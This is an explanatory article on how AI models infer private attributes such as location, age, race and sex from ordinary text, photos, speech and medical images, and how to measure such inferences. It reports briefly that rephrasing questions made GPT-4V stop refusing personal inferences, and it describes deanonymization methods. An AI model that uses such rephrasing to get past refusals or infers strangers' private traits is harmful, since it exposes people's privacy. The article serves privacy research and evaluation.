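# Measuring the unintended inferences that generative AI models make from ordinary text, photos and speech

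## What an unintended inference is

An unintended inference is a conclusion about a person that a model can draw from an input, although the developer did not aim for that ability and the person behind the input did not mean to reveal the fact. For example, a model may work out where someone lives or how old they are from material that never mentions either. Developers train large AI models for general usefulness rather than for any one job, and the models acquire abilities like this that nobody planned. Researchers began measuring these inferences only recently. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of them in language models.

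### The dormitory photo

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V a photo of a dormitory room with no one visible in it and asked where the occupant came from. GPT-4V is an early vision-language model from OpenAI, which means it takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model recognized a logo on the wall as the Green Bay Packers', a Wisconsin football team, and gave Wisconsin as the occupant's location.

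The researchers put the conclusion more loosely than the model did, saying that a Packers fan has a high probability of living in Wisconsin or having lived there. Their wording is better because people move away to study and football teams have fans in other states. Like this one, most unintended inferences are good guesses from a clue, but they may still be wrong about the person.

The photo is an ordinary input, meaning something a person wrote, photographed or recorded for their own purpose without thinking about what else it might reveal. For example, the occupant could have posted it under a pseudonym to ask how to arrange the room.

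This ability is hard to remove because users want a model that describes pictures to recognize a logo and know where the team plays. Such a skill is usually called dual use because it serves both helpful and harmful purposes, and developers now write of a "dual-use capabilities assessment". When Tömekçe and colleagues ran seven models on a set of Reddit photos, the models' ranking on personal questions closely matched their ranking on MMMU, a general test of visual understanding and reasoning. Seven models is a small sample, but the match suggests that improving a model's general visual skills also improves its ability to infer personal information.

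### What does not count

Inference differs from memorization, which is a model's reproduction of facts or text it saw in training. Staab and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter who complains online about a nasty intersection where they always wait for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The model's knowledge of hook turns came from its training data, but the commuter's location did not, which makes the answer an inference. Memorization can expose only people whose data went into training, but a model can also make inferences from a comment written after training. Deleting a person's records from the training data would stop a model from reciting them, but not from inferring where the person lives from such a comment. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the distinction as fundamental to the privacy of language models.

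If a post says "I live in Wisconsin", a model that reports Wisconsin is only reading. Reading and inference can be hard to distinguish, though. In another example from Tömekçe and colleagues, a kitchen photo included a document too small to read. Given a close-up, the model identified a Colorado state tax filing and answered that the person lived in Colorado. The document nearly states the answer, so the case tests visual recognition more than reasoning. It still fits the definition, because a tax form names a state without saying that the person lives there, and the model supplied that step.

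Some writers use a narrower definition. The online essay *Truesight*, which proposes a benchmark for guessing facts about authors, lists "boring explanations" that a test should rule out: the text states the fact, a place or company name gives it away, the formatting is distinctive, or the author's work was in the model's training data. That leaves only inference from style, such as word choice and patterns of error, so the Packers logo would not count. The narrow definition suits research on how models reason about style, but the wider one is more useful for privacy, because an inference from the logo still exposes the room's occupant.

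Leakage happens when someone shares a fact with a system and the fact reaches the wrong reader. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort personal-data incidents in language-model systems into five kinds. Their example of leakage is a 2025 security flaw in Meta's chatbot that let users see other people's private prompts. The model inferred nothing in that case. They also distinguish inference from aggregation by search, in which a model finds a fact that someone wrote down somewhere. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which matters because people use pets' names to recover passwords.

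Little AI privacy research has focused on inference. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, 43.6% with exposure of users' chats, and 5.8% with inferring attributes. The count is slightly unclear because the terminology varies. Mireshghallah and Li put papers on "attribute inference attacks" under training-data leakage, where the phrase traditionally means recovering facts about people in the training set, but *On the Privacy of LLMs* uses the same phrase for inferring traits such as health or demographics. Below, attribute inference means working out a personal characteristic that the input does not state.

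### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is what a model can do when someone asks it well and it does not refuse. A propensity is what the model tends to do in normal use. A safeguard is training or a separate filter meant to stop the model from giving certain answers.

When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V plain questions, it refused 54.5% of them on safety grounds and got 20.6% right. When they phrased the request differently, it refused none and got 77.6% right. A tester who used only the plain questions would have badly underestimated the model's ability. Refusals explain only part of the gap. If they count as wrong answers, the model was right on fewer than half of the plain questions it answered, so the way a tester asks affects the model's accuracy as well as whether it replies.

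A model may have a strong guess about a writer's background but not state it because training has discouraged such remarks. The absence of a stated guess is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot make one. For this reason, *Truesight* treats how readily a model volunteers personal guesses as a separate measurement and leaves it out of the proposed benchmark.

### Why the ability appears without anyone seeking it

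A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous quantities of text. Nobody labels the text with its author's age or home town. But different people continue the same sentence differently, so a model that can tell who is writing will predict better.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) illustrates the point with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe both sets. The three types are equally common. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe, and the articles have no bylines.

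Suppose that the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap. Half of all statements in the encyclopedia then come from the A set, so a model that ignores authorship faces a coin toss when it guesses which set the next statement will come from. Now take an article that opens with five A statements. Type B is impossible. A type O author picks from the A set half the time, so five in a row is a 1-in-32 event for type O and a certainty for type A. The odds are 32 to 1 that the author is type A, and the chance that the sixth statement also comes from the A set is about 98%. In general:

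P(next word | text so far) = Σ over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

The term P(author | text so far) is an inference about the writer. Models are not trained directly to estimate it, but a model that estimates it badly makes worse predictions.

Andreas tested whether a real network learns to do this by training a small one on 10,000 such articles, without any information about their authors. A linear readout of the network's internal state, taken partway through articles it had not seen, gave the author's type with 98% accuracy. Andreas also recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and it matched the ratings with 92% accuracy.

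Both results concern small networks and coarse facts. A reviewer's mood is much easier to infer than a home town, and Andreas concedes that real models do not recover the state of an author's mind so cleanly. The argument gives a reason to expect some ability of this sort, but no way to predict how accurately a given model will infer a given attribute.

GPT-4V needed broad knowledge of the world to interpret the logo in the dormitory, because knowing who writes what would not have helped. Such knowledge lets a model draw a conclusion from a small clue, for example by linking hook turns to Melbourne or the Packers to Green Bay. Vision-language models convert a picture into the same kind of internal units as words and process the two together, so they can apply what they learned from text about football to a photo of a wall.

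### Earlier systems

People have long judged strangers by their surroundings. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study in which Gosling and colleagues had observers rate the personalities of absent people from their offices and bedrooms. Neat rooms, for example, were associated with conscientiousness. Computers first made such inferences from large tables of records.

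For *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. Hospital datasets left out patients' names but often kept the other three fields, so anyone with both tables could match names to diagnoses. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney's earliest case was the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. The method works because two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 combinations, while Cambridge had only 54,805 voters. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that the three fields probably single out 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with 2000 census data and got 63%.

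Re-identification is the linking of an anonymous or pseudonymous text, profile or image to a named person or to another account. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, extended it from census fields to film ratings. Netflix had released the ratings of 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Their algorithm compared a few known ratings with every record, gave more weight to obscure films, and reported a match only when the best candidate scored well above the second-best. Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

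They then tried the algorithm on a few dozen users of the public Internet Movie Database and matched two of them. They presented this as a proof of concept and had no independent confirmation that the matches were right. They used one matched record to guess the person's politics and religious views, so re-identification led to attribute inference.

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) set out solely to infer personal attributes. They collected the Facebook Likes, profile details and test results of 58,466 American volunteers, reduced the Likes to at most 100 numbers per person, and fitted a separate statistical model for each trait. The result was 85% for political party and 88% for men's sexual orientation. Each figure is the chance that the model correctly tells apart two people, one drawn from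 each group, not the share of all people it labels correctly. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model mostly had to infer orientation from other Likes. Kosinski and colleagues also recognised that such predictions could help or harm people. They cite a retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from shopping records, where the same vouchers might please one woman and put another in danger from her family.

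### What changed

All three projects needed data organized in rows and a purpose-built method. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that attacks on anonymity used to require either structured data like this or hours of work by a skilled investigator, which kept most pseudonymous accounts safe in practice. Researchers who profiled authors from raw text also built special features for one or two attributes at a time, usually age and gender.

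A general model needs none of that. Staab and colleagues took off-the-shelf language models and, without further training, had each one infer eight attributes from Reddit comments, including income and place of birth. On the 2018 edition of PAN, a yearly author-profiling competition, GPT-4 beat the earlier dedicated approaches by a wide margin. The clues are mostly not new. Lermen and colleagues note that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would, but that the cost has fallen. Tömekçe and colleagues estimate that human labelling of the Reddit photos took about 40 hours and cost $1,400, while GPT-4V's run took five minutes and cost $12.

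Kosinski and colleagues had to collect true answers for a trait from hundreds or thousands of volunteers before they could predict it, so each of their predictions came with a measured error rate. A general model will answer questions about any trait, including those on which nobody has checked its accuracy, so its predictions may have no known error rate.

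## What makes an inference score meaningful

To find a model's error rate, a tester needs ground truth, the independently known correct answer for each person in the test. Accuracy is the share of the model's guesses that match the ground truth. A figure such as "90% accurate" means little unless the reader also knows the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the group.

### Rare attributes and common answers

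Suppose 2% of 10,000 people have an illness, and a model guesses from each person's posts whether they have it. The model is right for 90% of the people with the illness and 90% of the people without it.

| | Has the illness | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Model does not flag the person | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

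Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right. The model flags 1,160 people and only 180 of them are ill, so its precision is 15.5%. An employer who trusted the flags would be wrong about more than five in every six people flagged. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. A model that never flagged anyone would have 98% accuracy but 0% recall.

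In a test group of 5,000 ill people and 5,000 healthy ones, the same model flags 4,500 of the ill and 500 of the healthy, so its precision rises to 90%. Researchers often balance a test like this to get enough cases of a rare attribute, but the precision they measure does not apply to the general public. In the original group, the model would have to flag fewer than 2% of healthy people, instead of 10%, for even half of its flags to be right.

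Common answers cause a different problem. If 80% of the people in a test live in a city, a model can answer "city" every time and score 80% without using the input. That constant answer makes 20 mistakes per hundred people, and a model that scores 82% makes only two fewer. Testers can guard against this with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer. On a two-way question, the constant answer then scores 50%. Another common measure, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The illness model has an F1 score of 0.26.

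### Ranking and confidence

Many models can give a probability instead of a yes or no. The tester then picks a cut-off above which a guess counts as a flag. A higher cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks people across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a random person with the attribute scores higher than a random person without it. The figures that Kosinski and colleagues gave for Facebook Likes were AUCs. Suppose two people with the attribute score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair one person from each group, and the person with the attribute scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

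AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes different groups easier to compare. But when an attribute is rare, a model can have a high AUC even though most of the people it labels as having the attribute do not. The illness model has an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half), but its precision is 15.5%, meaning that only 15.5% of the people it labels ill are ill. The Facebook figures are also AUCs, so they do not show how often a man whom the model labelled gay was gay.

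A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the guesses it makes with 70% confidence are correct. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave current models a single text and asked who wrote it. On public texts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. But it was right 87% of the time on the quarter of its answers where its confidence was 25% or higher. Its overall accuracy therefore understates how reliable it is for someone who acts only on those answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, had the highest average confidence in the study but did very poorly.

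The Brier score measures calibration and informativeness together. The tester squares the gap between each guess's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), then averages the squares over all guesses. A lower score is better. A probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Similarly, *Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5 on dating-site essays by treating the model's probabilities for every label as the prediction, rather than only its top guess.

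The base rate also affects Brier scores. In the illness example, someone who gives every person a 2% chance scores 0.0196 without knowing anything about them. The model scores 0.10, about five times worse, if each of its answers counts as a certainty. If it instead gave the people it flags a 15.5% chance and everyone else 0.2%, it would score about 0.017, slightly better than the uniform guess. The model's answers therefore contain some information about these people, but expressing them as yes or no greatly overstates how much.

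### Where the correct answers come from

All of these scores assume that the ground truth is right. The most direct way to learn someone's age or income is to ask, but people may distort their answers, and they choose which questions to answer. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, let 303 EU residents check what OpenAI's GPT-4o would produce about them. In a separate survey, people worried most about a model producing their phone number, address or medical condition. But when participants chose which of 50 attributes to test, only four tested their phone number and nine a medical condition, while 105 tested their sex. The study therefore has the least evidence on some of the attributes people most want to protect.

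Honest answers can also be hard to compare with a model's. People move house and change jobs, so a wrong guess may have been right last year. The two answers may also differ in their level of detail. When Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on famous people, GPT-5 gave Japan as the home of the painter Hokusai. They counted this as an error under their scoring rule because the reference answer was Uraga, which is in Japan.

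If testers cannot ask the people concerned, they can have annotators read the posts or look at the photos and label what they can infer, as Staab, Tömekçe and their colleagues did for Reddit data. These labels include only what the annotators noticed. Suppose 200 photos reveal an attribute and the annotators spot it in 150. A perfect model flags all 200, but its measured precision is 75% because the other 50 count as false positives.

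Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, looked for this kind of error. They gave three small open vision-language models 8,000 photos and the original annotators' instructions, and asked whether each of 67 private attributes was present. The study tests recognition more than inference. For "age group", for example, the models had to say whether the attribute was present, not estimate an age.

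The models rarely missed an attribute that the annotators had marked, but they often marked attributes that the annotators had not. The annotators may have overlooked some of these, since only one person labelled each photo and each person labelled about 7,000. For each of the five attributes on which the three models agreed most, Hrynenko and colleagues had two people re-examine 50 photos that all the models had marked "present" and the annotator had marked "absent". The models were right in 70% of cases for spectators, 64% for age group, 40% for partly visible faces, 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender.

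Many of the models' real mistakes involved statues, drawings, dolls and animals. Some of these count as mistakes only because the people rechecking the photos counted only living people as subjects. With 50 photos per attribute, a figure like 64% could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Hrynenko and colleagues also rechecked only one kind of disagreement, so their results can't be used to correct the scores for the whole set. Still, human labels were clearly unreliable for age group and fairly reliable for gender, so the same measured precision could mean different things for the two attributes.

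Models may lean the same way with text. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), models rated texts from ten datasets as slightly more private than people did, averaging 2.6 compared with people's 2.4. Replacing human annotators with a model would save money but might therefore produce somewhat different ground truth.

For re-identification, a tester can start with people who publicly linked two of their own accounts, remove the link, and see whether a model can match the accounts. The tester then knows the correct answer for certain. But people who link their accounts are not trying to hide, and they may repeat the same stories and interests on both, so a model will probably do better on them than on someone who carefully keeps two identities apart.

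Confidential records avoid the problem of memorized answers. One of Desai's co-authors had been a program co-chair of ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and so had access to the record of who wrote each anonymous review. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the models could not have memorized who wrote them. But the reviewers were researchers, many of whom had published a great deal, so the results may not hold for people who write little online.

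Tests on invented people expose nobody's private life and have known answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SynthPAI* page describes a test with 294 synthetic Reddit profiles and 7,823 comments, in which 18 models guess up to eight attributes, such as income and birthplace. Graders compare each guess with human-curated labels and award 0, 0.5 or 1. Synthetic profiles can make the test circular. If a language model writes the comments of an imaginary nurse from Leeds, it may include clues that language models associate with nurses and Leeds, which another model will find more easily than the clues in a real nurse's posts.

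### Inferring or filling in

Even with perfect ground truth, a correct guess may depend very little on the input. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines this problem in an older type of system, classifiers trained on records about people. Earlier researchers had reported that an attacker who knew most of a person's record could use the classifier to infer a missing field, such as race. The paper compares these attacks with imputation, which fills a gap in the data with the most likely value given the other fields. Imputation, which survey researchers have studied since the 1970s, requires no access to the classifier.

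In one set of census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. Imputation was right 82% of the time and the best attack 83%, while two other attacks were right only 6% of the time. Across four tests of this kind, the best attack beat imputation by between one and five percentage points, and it used imputation's probabilities as part of its method. Most of the apparent leak from the classifier was therefore ordinary statistical prediction.

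Access to the classifier helped more when the attacker knew less about the population, because the classifier supplied population patterns that the attacker lacked. Jayaraman and Evans had each method pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas records. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, about 62% of imputation's picks were correct, compared with about 64% for an attacker who could also inspect the classifier's internals. With only 50 records, the figures fell to 24% and 50%.

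Researchers disagree about whether using population patterns to infer things about an individual counts as a privacy harm. Many regard learning about a population as ordinary science. Jayaraman and Evans side with the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argued that a population pattern is a privacy risk if it lets someone guess more accurately about an individual, whether or not that individual's data was used in training. Cormode's view seems more relevant to general-purpose models, because anyone who uses one can draw on population patterns without collecting any records.

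No sharp line separates inference from filling in, since the guess that a Packers fan comes from Wisconsin also depends on statistics about fans. But testers can remove parts of a particular input to measure how much it improves the guess. Desai and colleagues did this with 34 new research papers and the model Claude Opus 5.5. Given five keywords about a paper's topic and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, the model named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it had the full text and was asked to name the author, it succeeded for 76%. Reporting only the 76% would hide how much of the result comes from knowing who works on which topics.

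Models can also fill gaps in a text with memorized facts. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. When the text gave the person a different job from the public figure's, all three models tested followed the text. When it mentioned no job, the right label was "cannot determine", but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's job 17 percentage points more often than when the same text carried an invented name. Of its unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the public figure, so a tester who checked them against an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all. The effect disappeared when Wang and Song replaced the names with a placeholder.

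### What GPT-4o says from a name alone

Staufer and Morehouse's audit shows how hard it is to separate these explanations, because a name was almost the only input. The researchers had GPT-4o complete sentences that gave a person's name, an attribute and the first two letters of an answer, such as "bl" for eye colour. For each attribute, they tested five phrasings, each with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of letters. They also replaced the name with "this person" and adjusted for the result, so that an answer the model would give about anyone counted for less.

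The top guess was right 45% of the time overall. Accuracy was 94% for sex, 83% for sexual orientation, 78% for native language and 74% for eye colour, but only 4% for date of birth and 0% for height. It was 60% or higher for 11 of the 50 attributes. One of these was the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who tested it, presumably by answering zero. Two others, awards and place of education, were tested by three and ten people respectively.

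Comparing a model's score with what a constant answer would score helps to interpret it. Since 62% of the participants were male, answering "male" every time would have scored roughly 62% on sex. GPT-4o scored 94%, so it learned something from the names. On handedness, many models defaulted to "ambidextrous". GPT-4o was right for one participant out of 17, whereas answering "right-handed" every time would surely have been right for most of them.

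Staufer and Morehouse also checked whether GPT-4o was just giving the most common answer for sex, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour. If it were, it should do well on people with the most common trait and badly on everyone else. Accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which they think is hard to explain by naive guessing. They call the check exploratory, and some groups contained only one person.

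The two-letter hints weaken the check further. According to the paper, the random pairs always included a vowel, so "bl" and "br" could appear only when they began the participant's true answer. The test for a blue-eyed participant therefore contained "bl", while the test for a brown-eyed participant did not. The comparison with "this person" should offset some of this help, but nobody has shown how much. Some of the high accuracy on blue eyes may come from the hint rather than the name.

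Names also carry information about origin. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought that their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among those who did not. Accuracy was also higher for facts that people had seen or put online (61%) than for other facts (32%). This gap might reflect memorization, but the facts that people share online also include some that are easy to guess. Most participants who tested their sex said that it was available online, and none who tested their handedness did.

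A companion paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), concludes that memorization, inference and base-rate guessing look the same in a model's output. Some correct answers, though, are too specific to be luck. The chance of guessing a full date of birth is below 1 in 35,000, so a model that gives the right one for a celebrity has almost certainly seen it in training. To tell how a model got an ordinary person's eye colour right, a tester needs evidence from outside the output, such as whether the fact was ever online.

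### The TruesightBench proposal

The essay *Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, designed to deal with many of these problems. Its author said they had done none of the work and expected to do none for at least a year, and nobody appears to have published a finished version as of December 2026. The proposal is still a useful model of what a careful test would contain.

TruesightBench would score two tasks separately. In one, the model reads a short text and chooses the writer's native language, region, age band, education or profession from fixed options. In the other, it picks the author from a list of candidates. The tester varies the length of the list because a longer one makes the task harder. A combined score would hide the difference if a model were good at one task and poor at the other.

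The model would then repeat both tasks on altered copies of the same texts. One copy masks the names of people, places and organizations. Others standardize the punctuation, shuffle the sentences or paraphrase the whole text. A drop in accuracy after masking means the model relied on names. If accuracy holds after masking but drops after paraphrasing, the model probably relied on wording. When Desai and colleagues paraphrased peer reviews that had never been public, two models' success at naming the reviewer fell from about 41% to about 15%. The remaining 15% presumably came from the content of the reviews. Since a paraphrase can also lose facts, testers would check under the proposal that it keeps the original meaning.

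To control for memorization, TruesightBench would recruit writers whose work has never been in training data and compare them with public authors such as bloggers. This is a stricter condition than using private texts such as the conference reviews, because many of the reviewers had published other work that the models could have learned from. Fable 5.2 never named a reviewer from a review when it did not recognize that reviewer's name. A model cannot name someone it has never encountered, so a test with unseen authors has to ask for the author's attributes or supply a list of candidates with writing samples from each.

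The tester would either make the model choose one of several fixed options or record the probability it gives to each. This prevents a refusal from being mistaken for ignorance and sets a clear chance level, such as 25% with four options. Some developers do not expose the probabilities, and Staufer and Morehouse could not get them for GPT-5 or Grok-3. Forced choice also removes the option of answering "cannot tell". Wang and Song found that promising a bonus for specific labels raised the rate of unsupported ones by 12.4 percentage points. A forced-choice score is therefore a fair measure of capability but a poor guide to whether the text justifies the answer.

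The proposal includes four baselines. Random guessing and always giving the most common answer show what a model could score without reading the text. The stylometric baseline is a simple classifier that uses the frequency of small words, punctuation and sentence length, as researchers did before language models. If it scores as well as the model, the ability is not new. Human readers doing the same task under a time limit would show whether the model notices more than an attentive stranger would. The results would include accuracy, balanced F1 and Brier scores, and how performance changes with text length.

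Researchers have built parts of this separately. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) made AIDBench, which tests whether models can pick the author of an email, blog post or research paper from a list of candidates. SynthPAI covers guessing attributes, but with invented people. Desai and colleagues come closest, with private texts, paraphrased versions and a topic-only comparison, but they tested only whether models could name the author. No test yet covers attributes such as age and profession for real, recruited writers, with masked and paraphrased texts and all four baselines.

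## Inferences the input supports and inferences it does not

A model that must choose from a list of jobs will name one even if the photo contains no clue to the person's work. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company's account of how it tested the model, calls such an answer an ungrounded inference. It defines these as inferences "not justified by the information the user has provided", which for GPT-4V means the image and the text. Its examples are two questions about a picture of a person, "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

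OpenAI reasons that a picture alone typically cannot answer such questions, but some pictures can. A photo of a woman in uniform at the wheel of a fire engine is good evidence of her job, while a passport photo of the same woman is not. Whether an inference is grounded therefore depends on both the question and the input, so a list of forbidden questions can only approximate the set of ungrounded inferences.

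OpenAI measured how often GPT-4V refused questions of this kind. Outside testers had found that early versions often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about body weight and body positivity. In response, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests about people, which it called a conservative approach. Refusing too much can also withhold useful information. Blind people who tried GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like, which sighted people learn by looking.

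### OpenAI's categories for speech

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides inferences about a speaker into two categories. Ungrounded inferences "could not be determined solely from audio content". OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, politics, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. Sensitive trait attributions are inferences that could plausibly be determined from the audio, such as accent or nationality.

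OpenAI trained GPT-4o to treat inferences that a speaker's voice supports differently from those it does not. The model should refuse to say how intelligent a speaker is, but if a user asks about the speaker's accent, it should give a hedged answer, such as that they sound British. An early version of the model responded as intended 60% of the time, and the released version did so 84% of the time.

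That score combines both categories, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake remains. If half the questions belonged to each category, a model could score 84% by refusing every ungrounded question and handling 68% of the accent questions properly, or the reverse. The difference matters because guessing at strangers' criminal records could do far more harm than refusing too often.

The score also measures how the model behaves, not how accurate its guesses are. OpenAI built many of its audio tests by converting written questions into speech, and warned that the results may not reflect real intonation or background noise. A synthetic voice has no real occupation or religion, so a test that uses one can check whether the model declines to guess, but not whether a guess would have been correct.

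The wording of the definition also changed, from whether the input justifies an inference in 2023 to whether it determines one in 2024. Guessing Wisconsin from the Packers logo could pass the 2023 definition and fail a strict reading of the 2024 one, because the logo can justify the guess without determining the answer. OpenAI does not apply the strict reading consistently, since an accent does not determine nationality either. Its lists seem to reflect both how much a voice reveals and how much harm an answer could do.

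### Race in chest X-rays

OpenAI cites no measurements for its sorting of traits, which appears to rest on what people expect a voice to reveal. Medical images show why relying on such expectations is risky. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image classifiers to predict whether a patient was Asian, Black or White, using patients' self-reported race as the ground truth. The researchers treat self-reported race as a social category, not a biological one.

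The three main collections held about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on patients from a different one. Similar models also worked on chest CT scans and on X-rays of the hand and neck, but they worked less well on mammograms (AUC 0.81).

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the models were predicting race. They tested whether other facts about the patients could predict race without the image, and whether removing information from the image would stop the models from predicting it.

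| What the model was given | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with bone-density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

The signal remained detectable in severely degraded images. The models still performed well when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. One ninth of an image was usually almost as useful as the whole. At 4 × 4 pixels, the models did slightly better than chance. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

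Training a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases had a larger effect, giving an AUC of 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the labels suggest, although a smaller training set could also have lowered the score. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible.

Radiologists reportedly tend to believe that telling race from a medical image is almost impossible. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, guessed patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

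Yang and colleagues compared radiologists with CheXzero, a vision-language model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without demographic labels. They left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal state to predict patients' sex and race. The classifier had an AUC of 0.92 for identifying female patients and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task. Still, CheXzero had learned information about race without being deliberately trained to do so.

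Later researchers have found plausible sources for part of the signal, mostly in how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarizes work that identified viewing position, such as whether the beam enters through the patient's chest or back, as a major contributor. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view could hint at race if one racial group more often arrives very ill. The paper also summarizes work that predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone, with all anatomy discarded.

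Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, had AI models describe the differences between two sets of images. They trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays and compared those it confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. The differences mostly concerned medical devices, such as the position of breathing tubes, and how normal the lungs looked. Of the ten leading descriptions of the Asian group, seven stressed normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the classifier's predictions of race.

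This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system's top description matched the true difference only 47% of the time. The system can also only report differences that have names, so it would miss an unfamiliar pattern. Even a real difference between two groups of images may not be the one the classifier used.

The expert panel in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) was more cautious. It reviewed three visible features linked to a classifier's predictions of Black race and judged that two of them, lung volume and collarbone height, were probably side effects of other differences between the groups. The panel declined to read the third, how clearly the skeleton showed up, as a biological difference, citing the history of racism in medical research. Viewing position did not explain everything either,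 since it would have produced the opposite collarbone pattern.

In heart scans, too, a network seems to infer race from the area around the organ. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that a network could tell Black from White patients in MRI images of the heart with very high accuracy. The network responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Its accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped tightly around it.

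An X-ray can support an inference about race without showing any racial feature of the patient's body. Some of the evidence may come from how the hospital uses scans, such as which patients get which scan and at what stage of illness. This evidence is valid within the hospital system that produced it but may not hold elsewhere.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues found a clearer case in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, a 2017 preprint of a study that appeared in a journal in 2018. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained models on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients to estimate the risk of heart disease.

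The models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Their age estimates for British patients were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean age. They were less accurate at identifying current smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

The AUC for sex was the same for 12,026 British research volunteers, about 90% of them White and most without diabetes, as for 999 patients from American screening clinics, most of them Hispanic and diabetic. The model therefore probably did not rely on a quirk of one population. But both groups came from the same two sources as the training images, so the test does not measure how well the model would work on images from a third source.

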